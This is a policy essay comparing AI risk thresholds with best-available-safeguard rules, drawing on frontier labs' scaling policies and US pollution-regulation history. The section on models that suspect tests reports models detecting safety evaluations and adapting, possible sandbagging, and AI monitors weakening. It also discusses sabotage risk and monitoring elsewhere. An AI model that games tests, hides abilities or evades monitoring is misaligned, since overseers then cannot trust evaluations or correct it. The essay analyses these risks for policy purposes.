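Anthropic released version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all frontier developers do. If one of them pauses to build better safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It also doubted that it could meet the highest levels of its old policy alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably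 need help from the national security community.

The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Maintain or improve its existing ASL-3 safeguards | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
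| Ability to replace the rare experts needed to develop new types of such weapon | Extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded teams, probably including security against theft by states |
| Enough access and ability to carry out sabotage that could lead to a catastrophe | Report on the models' abilities and behaviour, and on how it monitors them | A strong argument that the models will not carry out such sabotage |
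| Ability to automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams | Pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work, and publish externally reviewed risk reports | A strong argument that covers state-backed attackers, the company's own staff and the models themselves |

Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will. For the other two thresholds, its own plan is clearly weaker than what it recommends to everyone.

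The "strong argument" replaces the lists of controls in the earlier versions, which Anthropic had come to see as too rigid. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such an argument about the risk of sabotage. The company argues that its models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the flaws it knows about should do little harm, and that it is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive flaws. It then argues that its monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if it were wrong. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

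An argument of this kind can consider safeguards invented after the policy was written. But a list of controls is easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether a company has a particular filter, while two experts can read the same 70-page argument and disagree about whether it is strong. Anthropic accepts that developers may differ widely on what makes a good argument, and would prefer independent bodies to judge the arguments.

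The new policy drops the general commitment to pause. It commits Anthropic to delay in two situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the automated research threshold. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The second is when there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show they have contained the risk, and Anthropic has yet to match them. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. If it justifies going ahead largely by comparing its risks with those of its competitors, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in its governance, must approve the decision.

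According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could lower if its competitors did not keep up. Under the new policy, they say, it starts with weaker safeguards and has to strengthen them if its competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### Crossing the research threshold

The threshold for automated research had its first real use within months of the rewrite. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts the threshold as crossed if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

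Progress has "doubled" in speed here if one year brings as much improvement as two normal years. Suppose that in a normal year, companies use three times as much computing power for training and become three times as efficient at using it, a ninefold improvement. Doubled progress would then mean an 81-fold improvement in a single year. Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

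In July 2026, Anthropic considered a case where AI tools dramatically speed up progress but other factors slow it down, so the overall pace stays the same. It decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to detect a process that feeds on itself.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A document issued a day earlier for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, stated that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier document is about a single model and the filing is about the direction of the company's research.

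METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, had already questioned the company's earlier assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. A capability threshold and a risk threshold would therefore have led to different conclusions about the same models. The capability threshold is more cautious here, which is useful in an early warning, but this also makes it easier for a company to argue that crossing it does not matter. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the same risk report, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, wrote that he expects developers to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems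 harmless.

Crossing the research threshold requires Anthropic to carry out the plan in the last row of the table, but does not by itself require it to stop. Anthropic would have to delay only in the two situations described above.

### The argument over the pause

Critics of the rewrite disagree about whether the new policy or the broken promise was the bigger fault. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, defended it in a personal post, *responsible scaling policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself.

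Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's staff encouraged that impression. He quotes one of them, Evan Hubinger, telling a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". He also quotes another critic, Oliver Habryka, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who prefers the new version, concedes that the company and many of its employees made the early commitments sound much firmer than they turned out to be, and that this was poor judgment.

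Mowshowitz objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise, and that only the anger that follows a broken commitment enforces a voluntary one. He does not think Anthropic should have paused merely to keep its word. He also identifies a difference in substance that Karnofsky's defence does not fully answer. The old escape clause applied when a competitor had reached a dangerous level of capability, or was about to, without proper safeguards. Anthropic could then argue that its own model would add little to the danger. Under version 3, Anthropic can be the first to reach that point. Its commitment to delay when it is in the lead covers part of this gap, but only if there is clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up. A company three months ahead may be adding a great deal of risk and still not meet that condition.

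Williams and Freund also began with a negative view but became more positive. They accept the collective action argument and had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think it is better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour, especially since the old rule gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They also welcome the risk reports, which cover some models used only within the company. But they still see a loss, because a pause by Anthropic would have sent a credible signal that the danger was serious. A report that describes the risk as unacceptably high and then justifies releasing the model anyway is unlikely to have the same effect. Anthropic also still sets its own goals and largely assesses its own progress.

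They also argue that if the problem really is collective action, Anthropic should push much harder for regulation. Its chief executive, Amodei, has since pushed harder, and in November 2026 he proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023, also uses capability thresholds. Its 2025 version has two levels for each type of danger. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, when only the company's own staff can use it.

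OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. In response, according to Constantin, the company paused about two weeks of training intended to prepare models for deployment and put its largest training run on hold. It also required a new monitoring system for training its most capable models. The system checks every token (a word or piece of a word) that a model processes, is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, and adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed.

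Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. The company had not adopted the threshold with Astra in mind, and it accepted the result. But like Anthropic, OpenAI was revising its limits just as its models reached them. It announced in August that it was rewriting the framework because the existing one no longer suited the systems it was building.

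The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also commits to remaining more protective than the other developer.

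Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". The February 2025 version described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic took much the same position a year later in version 3. All three companies have made their protections depend to some extent on what their competitors do, although OpenAI set the most explicit conditions for relaxing its safeguards.

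### What the state laws add

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but does not itself set a capability or risk threshold. The framework must explain how the company defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk, how it applies safeguards, and how it considers both before releasing a model or using it extensively internally. The state can fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation. If the company materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

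So the law can stop a company from quietly ignoring its limit, but not from openly choosing a weaker one. A developer could set its threshold for biological weapons so high that none of its models would reach it for years. As long as it described its approach accurately and followed it, it would be hard to show a violation.

Anthropic meets its legal obligations through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. California probably cannot enforce a commitment that appears only in the voluntary policy.

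The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". That is a risk threshold in words, although a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant. Amendments agreed with the governor removed the prohibition and brought the law close to California's, so that it mainly requires developers to publish safety frameworks. The Illinois law also covers safety frameworks. The European Union's Code of Practice goes further by requiring developers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves.

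### The case for thresholds

Companies have found AI risk thresholds hard to measure, revised them as their models came close to reaching them, and made exceptions for competition. Almost all of these problems arose with limits that companies had set for themselves, and the case for a threshold set by a government is considerably stronger.

A risk threshold concerns how likely people outside the company are to come to harm, which is what they care about. A rule about filters or training practices is useful only if it reduces that likelihood. Koessler and colleagues add that a government can express very different dangers in the same units, such as expected deaths, and so avoid spending heavily on one while neglecting a larger one. If the government sets the limit in advance, a company that has spent billions of dollars on a model cannot then decide that whatever risk the model poses is acceptable.

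A threshold also applies when the available safeguards are poor, whereas a best-available rule would let a company release a dangerous model as long as it used the best safeguards available. This difference matters most in a young field. When engineers have spent decades improving a pollution filter, the best one is usually good, and requiring it will prevent most of the harm. Nobody can assume the same about methods for controlling AI systems that did not exist a year ago.

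The possibility of having to stop also gives companies a reason to improve. Anthropic says its old policy made safeguards a requirement for launching a model, which pushed its staff to develop them faster. OpenAI paused in August after its largest model approached a limit that the company had written down beforehand. These examples show that a threshold can change what a developer does before it releases a model, although both companies had other reasons to be careful, and the examples don't prove that a legal limit would work as well.

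The collective action argument that Anthropic gave for dropping its pause supports a common limit. A company that stops alone may lose its position to a less careful competitor, but if the same limit applies to all of them, none gains by ignoring it. Developers in countries without such a law would still be a problem, so Anthropic recommends that governments harmonise their standards. It also thinks third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are adequate. Koessler and colleagues similarly think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose the acceptable level of risk, since the choice involves judgments about the value of lives and how cautious to be under uncertainty.

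By December 2026, OpenAI was making a similar case, proposing that all developers should have to show they have adequate safeguards at each of a series of shared thresholds before building more capable systems (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The company wants the first check to measure how well people can monitor a model, but it has not specified where that threshold should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.

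## What a regulator must know to enforce each kind of rule

A threshold is useful only if someone can tell when a company has crossed it. This is much harder for some thresholds than for others, as the factory on the river shows.

Suppose several factories discharge the same toxic metal into a river, and the fish downstream are dying. To enforce a limit on the metal in the river, the regulator has to know how much the fish can tolerate, measure how much is in the water, and prove how much came from one factory rather than from its neighbours or an old mine. To set a best-available limit, the regulator has to know which filters exist, how well they work and what they cost. An inspector then only has to take a sample at the end of the factory's pipe to enforce it.

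The difference shrinks if the regulator converts the harm-based limit into a number for each pipe in advance, as American permit writers now do. An inspector can check that number as easily as a technology-based limit. But someone first has to work out how much pollution the river can take and divide that amount among the factories. The US Congress has twice replaced a harm-based law with a technology-based one after agencies made little progress under the harm-based law.

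### Water pollution before 1972

Under the Federal Water Pollution Control Act of 1956, the federal government could act only after damage had happened. Officials had to show that a discharge had endangered people's health or welfare or, after a 1965 amendment, that it had reduced an interstate river below the state's quality standard. *Water Pollution Abatement Program*, a March 1972 report by Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office, explained that even with testing, officials could find it difficult to connect a change in the water to a particular town or factory.

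The procedure was also slow. Federal and state officials first held a conference to identify polluters. If a polluter ignored the conference's recommendations, the government had to hold a public hearing before it could go to court. The minimum waiting periods alone added up to 58 weeks. By the end of February 1971, the government had held 51 conferences covering more than 1,300 municipalities and 1,700 industrial plants. It had held four hearings and gone to court once, and it did neither after 1961. At one conference in 1963, officials set a schedule for 17 polluters, and none kept to it. Eight years later, seven had finished the work, two had closed, and three had not even submitted preliminary plans.

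In 1970, federal officials began to use the Refuse Act of 1899 against industrial polluters. The act prohibited plants from discharging waste into navigable waters without a permit, so the government could show a violation without showing any damage to the river. By October 1971, the EPA had referred 73 cases to the Department of Justice. The GAO found that enforcement under this act was faster and more effective, and told Congress that if the law limited each discharge, officials would only have to show that a polluter had exceeded its limit.

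Congress made this change in 1972. The Congressional Record of the Senate debate the year before describes the bill as a "major change in the enforcement mechanism", from water quality standards to limits on discharges. The new law required forecasts of costs instead. A U.S. Senate (1977) report cites a commission's prediction that the stricter second round of limits, due in 1983, would raise prices by only 1.1 percent on average by 1985. The commission also expected few plants to close, and expected many of those to be old, small ones that could not have survived the next decade anyway.

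The GAO's report is good evidence that tracing harm was difficult, but it also shows that officials were reluctant to use the powers they had. They had sent only 14 formal notices under the 1965 amendment by February 1971, but 87 by the end of that year, with no change in the law. In one state, the water agency asked the attorney general to enforce an order in 1955, and getting a judgment took 11 years. A government can neglect a best-available rule in the same way. Writing a limit for every pipe is also a lot of work. By October 1971 the government had received 19,000 permit applications under the Refuse Act and issued six permits.

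The period after 1972 is in one way better evidence than the change itself, because regulators had to run both systems under the same law. Congress kept harm-based limits as a backup for rivers that the best techniques did not protect. According to the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, regulators ignored key parts of the harm-based system for nearly two decades.

### Toxic air pollutants, 1970 to 1990

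The Clean Air Act of 1970 required the EPA to list hazardous air pollutants and set emission standards that would protect public health with "an ample margin of safety". The agency had to decide what was safe, but it did not have to trace anyone's illness to a particular plant.

In twenty years the EPA listed eight substances as hazardous air pollutants. They were beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides, arsenic and coke oven emissions (Congressional Research Service, *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act*, 2026). By 1990 the EPA had finished standards for all but coke oven emissions. Those standards covered only some of the sources (Garrett and Winner, *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, 1992).

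Much of the trouble was that the EPA had not found a risk-free dose of these carcinogens, so some environmental groups argued that an ample margin of safety meant no emissions at all. Garrett and Winner write that this would have put many major industries out of business. The EPA was therefore under pressure either to read the statute loosely or to shut a huge number of plants, and near-continuous litigation followed many of the standards it did issue.

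In 1987, a federal appeals court settled part of the dispute in a case about vinyl chloride. It ruled that the EPA did not have to require zero emissions. The agency had to set an acceptable level of risk based only on health, and could then consider cost and feasibility when it added the margin of safety. But the court did not say what level of risk was acceptable. When the EPA turned to benzene, its options included limiting the most exposed person's risk to one in 10,000 or to one in a million. Its models typically assumed that this person stayed beside the plant 24 hours a day for 70 years, which critics thought exaggerated the real danger.

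The deadlines made things worse, because the EPA was supposed to propose standards within 180 days of listing a pollutant. A Senate committee later called this unrealistic. The agency therefore had a good reason not to list a pollutant until it had nearly finished work on the standards. Some observers also thought that toxic emissions mainly affected factory workers, whom other rules already protected. That became harder to believe in 1989, when the government published the first national inventory of toxic releases.

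Even then, nobody knew how much harm the pollution did. The EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary* gives two estimates of annual cancer deaths on the same page, 1,000 to 3,000 and 300 to 1,500.

### After the switch

Congress rewrote the programme in 1990. It listed 189 pollutants itself and told the EPA to base its first standards on what the best-performing plants achieve, an approach that does not require an estimate of risk. The agency had two years to issue standards for 40 categories of plant and ten years to finish the rest. It has issued them for more than 230 categories, according to the Congressional Research Service.

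This is a big improvement, but seven and 230 are not directly comparable, because each old standard covered one substance and each new one covers a type of plant, such as refineries or steel mills. The technology basis also doesn't explain all of the improvement. Congress made the most contested decision for the agency by writing the list, and it added a timetable and a fallback under which states would set limits if the EPA was late. Still, the technology basis removed a major obstacle, because the EPA could write a rule for copper smelters without first deciding how much arsenic people could safely breathe. The Congressional Research Service's report *Air Toxics* is more guarded, crediting the EPA with progress under some of the programmes that Congress created in 1990.

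Companies and environmental groups kept suing, but they now argued mostly about engineering. *Sierra Club v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Roberts, 2004), a court opinion about copper smelters, describes an earlier dispute over plants that burn hazardous waste. The EPA had identified the equipment that the best plants used, then set the emission limit at the level of the worst plant with that equipment. The court rejected this, partly because some of the best plants had combined the equipment with other devices.

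In the smelter case, the EPA had limited total dust instead of setting separate limits for lead, arsenic and other metals. The Sierra Club objected, but the court allowed it. The metals are always present in the dust, and equipment that catches the dust catches them too. Disputes like these can take years, but measurements at the plants can mostly settle them. The EPA could not have used measurements to decide whether a risk of one in 10,000 was acceptable.

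### What legal scholars made of it

In 1985, the legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Richard Stewart argued that uniform technology standards waste billions of dollars a year, because a plant has to install the same controls as its competitors even if its costs are much higher or its pollution does much less damage. They also thought the standards required too much information, since an agency has to study the engineering of every industry and defend its conclusions in court. They preferred that the government cap total pollution and let companies trade permits. The regulator would need to monitor each plant's emissions, but the companies would work out the cheapest way to reduce them.

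Howard Latin defended uniform standards the same year. He thought critics were comparing real standards with an ideal alternative that no agency had the knowledge or staff to run. He argued that a uniform standard takes less research and gives companies fewer opportunities to obstruct it or plead for special treatment. Wendy Wagner made a stronger case in 2000, arguing that agencies can write technology standards fairly quickly and enforce them predictably, while harm-based laws require answers that scientists often cannot provide.

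The history above supports Latin and Wagner on this point. It does not show that the resulting rules were worth what they cost, because a count of standards does not measure how much illness those standards prevented. It is also weak evidence against Ackerman and Stewart, who proposed something quite different from the old harm-based laws. The 1990 law included the kind of trading scheme they wanted, for the pollution that causes acid rain. But trading requires a common unit. A tonne of sulphur dioxide from one power station is roughly interchangeable with a tonne from another, whereas AI regulators have no equivalent unit of risk.

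Many technology-based rules use a feasibility test, under which the regulator tightens a limit until going further would close a substantial part of the industry. Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner objected in 2010 that an industry's ability to pay has little to do with how much harm it causes. For example, suppose a very profitable industry could spend $100 million to prevent one death, while a struggling industry could prevent 20 deaths for $5 million but would have to close plants to pay for it. A feasibility test would require the first expense and might not require the second. They would have agencies compare costs with benefits instead.

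Masur and Posner's logic is sound, but their alternative brings back the problem that stalled the EPA before 1990. An agency that weighs costs against benefits needs to know roughly how many deaths a rule would prevent, and the EPA's two estimates for air toxics ranged from 300 to 3,000 a year. Masur and Posner do have a point about feasibility tests, which require an agency to predict closures, because that is difficult too. Six copper smelters of the relevant kind were operating when the EPA proposed its rule, and four suspended operations while the agency was still taking comments, so it would have been hard to say in advance which closures the rule would cause.

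### The grey zone

An AI regulator enforcing a risk threshold would face both of the EPA's old problems, tracing harm to its source and estimating risk in advance. An attacker might use three companies' models along with textbooks and search engines, and investigators might never find out which of them made the difference. The regulator also can't wait for a catastrophe and then trace it, so it would have to estimate the risk beforehand. That is harder than it was for a toxic metal, because nobody can try out a biological attack in a laboratory.

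Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" between the point where a developer can no longer make a good case that its model's risk is low and the point where someone can make a widely convincing case that the risk is high. He thinks the gap could be vast. Anthropic stayed in this zone for at least nine months from May 2025 because biology tests were inconclusive and the results of a laboratory trial were ambiguous.

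Suppose the law allows a model to raise the annual chance of a successful attack by up to 0.1 percentage points, and the evidence is consistent with an increase of anywhere from 0.01 to 1 percentage point. Whether the company can release the model then depends on who has the burden of proof. If the regulator must show that the risk is over the limit, the company can release it, much as factories could keep discharging waste before 1972. If the company must show that the risk is under the limit, it has to wait, possibly for years.

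Someone who favours thresholds could reasonably argue that the company should wait, especially if the limit applies to every developer. A drug company has to show that its product is safe enough before selling it, and a 1 percent chance of a biological attack is far worse than most side effects. But a drug company can run a clinical trial, while an AI developer may have no way to get the evidence it needs. The history of air toxics regulation also suggests that regulators may avoid using a rule if applying it strictly would shut down an industry.

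Something similar seems to have happened inside Anthropic. Under the old policy, deciding that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds would have required a pause, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to decide that it had not. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions. He was defending a change he had spent a year pushing for, so he had reason to emphasise the old policy's faults. Still, his account fits the EPA's reluctance to list pollutants when each listing started a deadline it couldn't meet. If a finding would have severe consequences, the people responsible for making it have an incentive not to.

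Under a best-available rule, a regulator could require every developer to match the best misuse filters in use without deciding whether the risk is 0.01 or 1 percent. Such a rule would also be politically easier to adopt. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible, and that requiring a practice is much easier when developers already follow it.

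### When a model suspects a test

The estimates are becoming less reliable for another reason. Developers and regulators learn about a model's risks largely by testing it, which works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its newer models can often detect tests.

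If a model behaves well but suspects it is being tested, evaluators can't be sure it would do the same with real users, although it might. A model might also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately doing badly on the test. In the example above, a reassuring result might once have lowered the top of the range from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, which would have let the company show that it met the limit. If the model probably recognised the test, the same result should lower the estimate much less, so the grey zone is wider.

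Developers can make their tests more realistic, and they can monitor models in use. OpenAI monitors its models during training and when its own staff use them. But monitoring is getting harder too, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Developers typically have one AI system review another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. The institute's tests indicate that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

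Regulators could also rely less on tests of the finished model. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how AI researchers use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. They object that researchers typically argue a model is safe because its developer found no problems when the model was ready for release. In aviation, they write, an engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only part of the evidence. An AI regulator could similarly ask what a developer did during training to limit dangerous knowledge, which is closer to the information a best-available rule needs. But the safety engineering methods that Feakins and colleagues recommend also include setting an acceptable level of risk, so a regulator using them could not avoid that question entirely.

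### Whether the best is good enough

A best-available rule also requires measurement, because the regulator has to know which of two safeguards works better. A flawed test can give the wrong answer, but it may still rank the safeguards correctly if it overstates both equally. For instance, if two filters score 99 and 95 percent on a test that is too easy, the first may well be better even if both do much worse against real attackers. But test awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, might not affect all safeguards equally. It could make a safeguard that relies on the model behaving well look better than it is, without affecting the test results for a lock on the server room.

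Choosing between different kinds of safeguard is harder still. Karnofsky is unsure whether Anthropic was right to put so much effort into protecting its model weights rather than improving its security more broadly, and whether its work on misuse filters for biological and chemical weapons was worthwhile. To answer either question, Anthropic would need at least a rough estimate of how much each measure reduces the risk, and a threshold requires the same kind of estimate.

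More seriously, a regulator cannot tell from a ranking of safeguards how much risk remains. A pollution filter normally works as well next year as it does today, but the best available AI monitor could become less effective as the models it watches change, and a developer using it would still comply with a rule requiring the best monitor. Similarly, if RAND is right that nobody can yet keep out the most capable state hackers, a developer could have the best security in the industry and still lose a dangerous model to them. To decide whether the developer should train that model anyway, a regulator would have to estimate how likely the theft is and what the thieves could do with the model.

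## How developers behave at the permitted limit

Companies adapt to whatever a regulator measures. A company that wanted only to comply with the law at the lowest cost would behave differently under a fixed risk threshold than under a rule requiring the best available techniques. A simple model of such a company shows where each rule is weak.

### A model of the two rules

Let a be the chance per year that an AI model would contribute to a catastrophe if it had no safeguards. The safeguards remove a share e of this risk, so the residual risk is a × (1 − e). For example, if a is 0.005 (1 in 200) and the safeguards remove 99 percent of it, the residual risk is 0.00005 (1 in 20,000).

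Under a risk threshold T, the developer has to keep the residual risk at or below T. Safeguards cost money, so a developer that minimises its costs adds them only until the residual risk equals T. If a is the risk without safeguards and e is the share of it that the safeguards remove, this happens when e = 1 − T/a. If a is already below T, the developer needs no safeguards. Under a best-available rule, the developer has to reach e\*, the share of risk that the best available safeguards remove, whatever T is. The residual risk is then a × (1 − e\*), which rises and falls with a.

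Suppose that T is 0.0001 (1 in 10,000) and that e\* is 0.99. Both numbers are invented.

| Risk without safeguards (a) | Share removed under the threshold | Residual risk under the threshold | Residual risk under the best-available rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | None | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.001 | 90% | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.005 | 98% | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |

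When a is 0.005, the best-available rule leaves half as much risk as the threshold permits. The developer subject to the threshold could cut its risk further with safeguards already on the market, but it has no legal reason to. The two rules are equally strict when a is 0.01, which is T divided by (1 − e\*). Above that value, the best-available rule permits more risk than the threshold does, and when a is 0.05 it permits five times as much. To meet the threshold in that case, the developer would have to invent safeguards that fail only a fifth as often as the best available ones, or keep the model off the market.

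A best-available rule removes the slack that a threshold leaves when models are fairly safe, and a threshold caps the risk when models become more dangerous. Which effect matters more for AI depends on whether *a* is above or below the crossover point, and nobody knows *a* with any precision.

In practice, no developer could hit T exactly. If a developer's estimate of the residual risk might be too low by a factor of two, and the penalty for exceeding the limit is large, it will aim for 0.00005. When a is 0.005, that margin eliminates the difference between the two rules. But the developer has a reason to leave a margin only if someone would find out that it had exceeded the limit. If the regulator accepts the developer's own best estimate, it will leave no margin. And if the developer can submit the lowest of five defensible estimates, the true risk will probably be above T.

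### Cars just past the line

Carmakers provide some of the clearest evidence that companies aim for the exact limit. In 2012, the economists James Sallee and Joel Slemrod studied the American gas guzzler tax, which rises in steps as fuel economy gets worse. A car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon escapes the tax, while one rated at 22.4 costs its maker $1,000. If carmakers ignored the steps, about as many cars would fall just below each step as just above it. Sallee and Slemrod found clearly more just above. They found a similar pattern in window-sticker ratings, which are rounded to whole numbers, so a tiny improvement can add a full mile per gallon.

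Those carmakers did at least make their cars slightly more efficient. In Japan, the regulations led some carmakers to make their cars heavier. The Japanese fuel-economy standard also uses steps, with easier targets for heavier cars, so a car just under a step can qualify for an easier target by gaining weight. Koichiro Ito and Sallee (2018) compared the weights of cars on the Japanese market with the smooth distribution they would expect without the steps. They estimated that the policy had made about 10 percent of cars heavier, by an average of 110 kilograms. When the government moved the steps, the clusters of cars moved with them, so buyers' tastes are an unlikely explanation. Heavier cars burn more fuel and do more damage in collisions.

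Japan bases its targets on the most efficient cars already on sale, so this is a case of companies gaming a best-available rule. They could do so because a car's weight determined whether it got an easier target. AI laws similarly use computing power and revenue to decide which developers have duties. A developer planning a training run of slightly more than 10^25 operations could shrink it just enough to avoid the European Union's extra requirements for models with systemic risk, and the resulting model would be about as dangerous.

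### What happens between measurements

Companies can also meet a limit only while someone is measuring. Many American air monitors have taken samples only once every six days, on dates the EPA publishes in advance. In 2021, the economist Eric Zou used satellite data to find that particle pollution near these monitors was about 1.6 percent lower on sampling days than on other days. The difference was largest when pollution was high and the area was in danger of breaking the national standard. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on sampling days, which suggests that officials were helping to reduce pollution when it would be measured.

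The average difference in Zou's study was only 1.6 percent, and nobody necessarily broke a law. Volkswagen's defeat device was much worse. The company programmed its diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the length of the drive, and to run the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the EPA's 2015 notice of violation. The notice covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, and Volkswagen acknowledged that about 11 million worldwide had the software. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable instruments on ordinary roads.

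These cases don't favour either type of rule. Volkswagen would have had the same incentive to cheat whether its limit came from medical research or from the best catalyst on the market. The remedy is to measure at times and places the company can't predict.

Outside checks on AI developers still mostly happen on a schedule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. The company must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. This partly fills the gap between reports, but the company itself decides whether a model qualifies.

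### Why many factories stay well below the limit

Many factories pollute far less than their limits allow, although the model predicts that companies will pollute up to the limit, less a margin. In 1999, the economists John McClelland and John Horowitz reported that American pulp and paper mills as a group discharged only about half the organic pollution their water permits allowed.

Mills that discharge less than the law allows do so partly to leave a margin for error. A mill's discharge varies with the weather, the product it is making and the health of the bacteria in its treatment tanks. Suppose the limit is a monthly average of 30 milligrams per litre, and the mill's monthly figures vary around their long-run average with a standard deviation of about 5 milligrams. The mill would break the law about every other month if it aimed for 30, but only about once in 44 months if it aimed for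 20. Staying well below the limit may therefore be the cheapest way to avoid fines, rather than a sign of generosity.

Treatment equipment also comes in large units. A mill that needs to remove 85 percent of its waste may find that the smallest adequate system removes 93 percent, and that running it below capacity saves little. Equipment bought to control one pollutant often removes others too. Some companies also stay below the limit because they want to please their neighbours or expect a stricter limit later.

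Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2008) tested how much enforcement matters, using discharge records from the same industry. They found that when regulators fined a mill, other mills reduced their discharges too, including those already well within their permits. Mills that had been breaking the law often cut their pollution by much more than they needed to. This fits companies widening their margins when they think a violation will cost more, and is hard to explain if they over-comply only because of their equipment or good intentions.

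These studies are good evidence against the simplest version of the model, but they apply only partly to AI. A paper mill reports its discharges regularly and can expect a fine if they are too high. If an AI developer's true residual risk is twice the permitted level, most years will pass without any sign of it, so fear of an accidental violation will not push the developer to leave much margin.

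Misuse filters are also easier to adjust than treatment tanks. A developer can make a filter slightly more lenient in an afternoon, and has commercial reasons to, because a strict filter blocks some legitimate customers. Karnofsky writes that to keep its filters strong, the company has to deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests and customers' requests for exemptions, among other things. However, once a developer has built a good filter for its most dangerous model, the developer can use it on weaker models at little extra development cost. Some developers may also do more than the law requires because their staff are worried about the risks, although a regulator can't count on that.

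### Filling up the clean air

A limit on pollution in the air leaves a different kind of slack, because the air in some places is already much cleaner than the limit requires. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970, the EPA set national limits for common pollutants and initially approved state plans that would have let clean regions become as polluted as those limits permitted, so a region with an eighth of the permitted sulphur dioxide could have let its level rise to eight times what it was.

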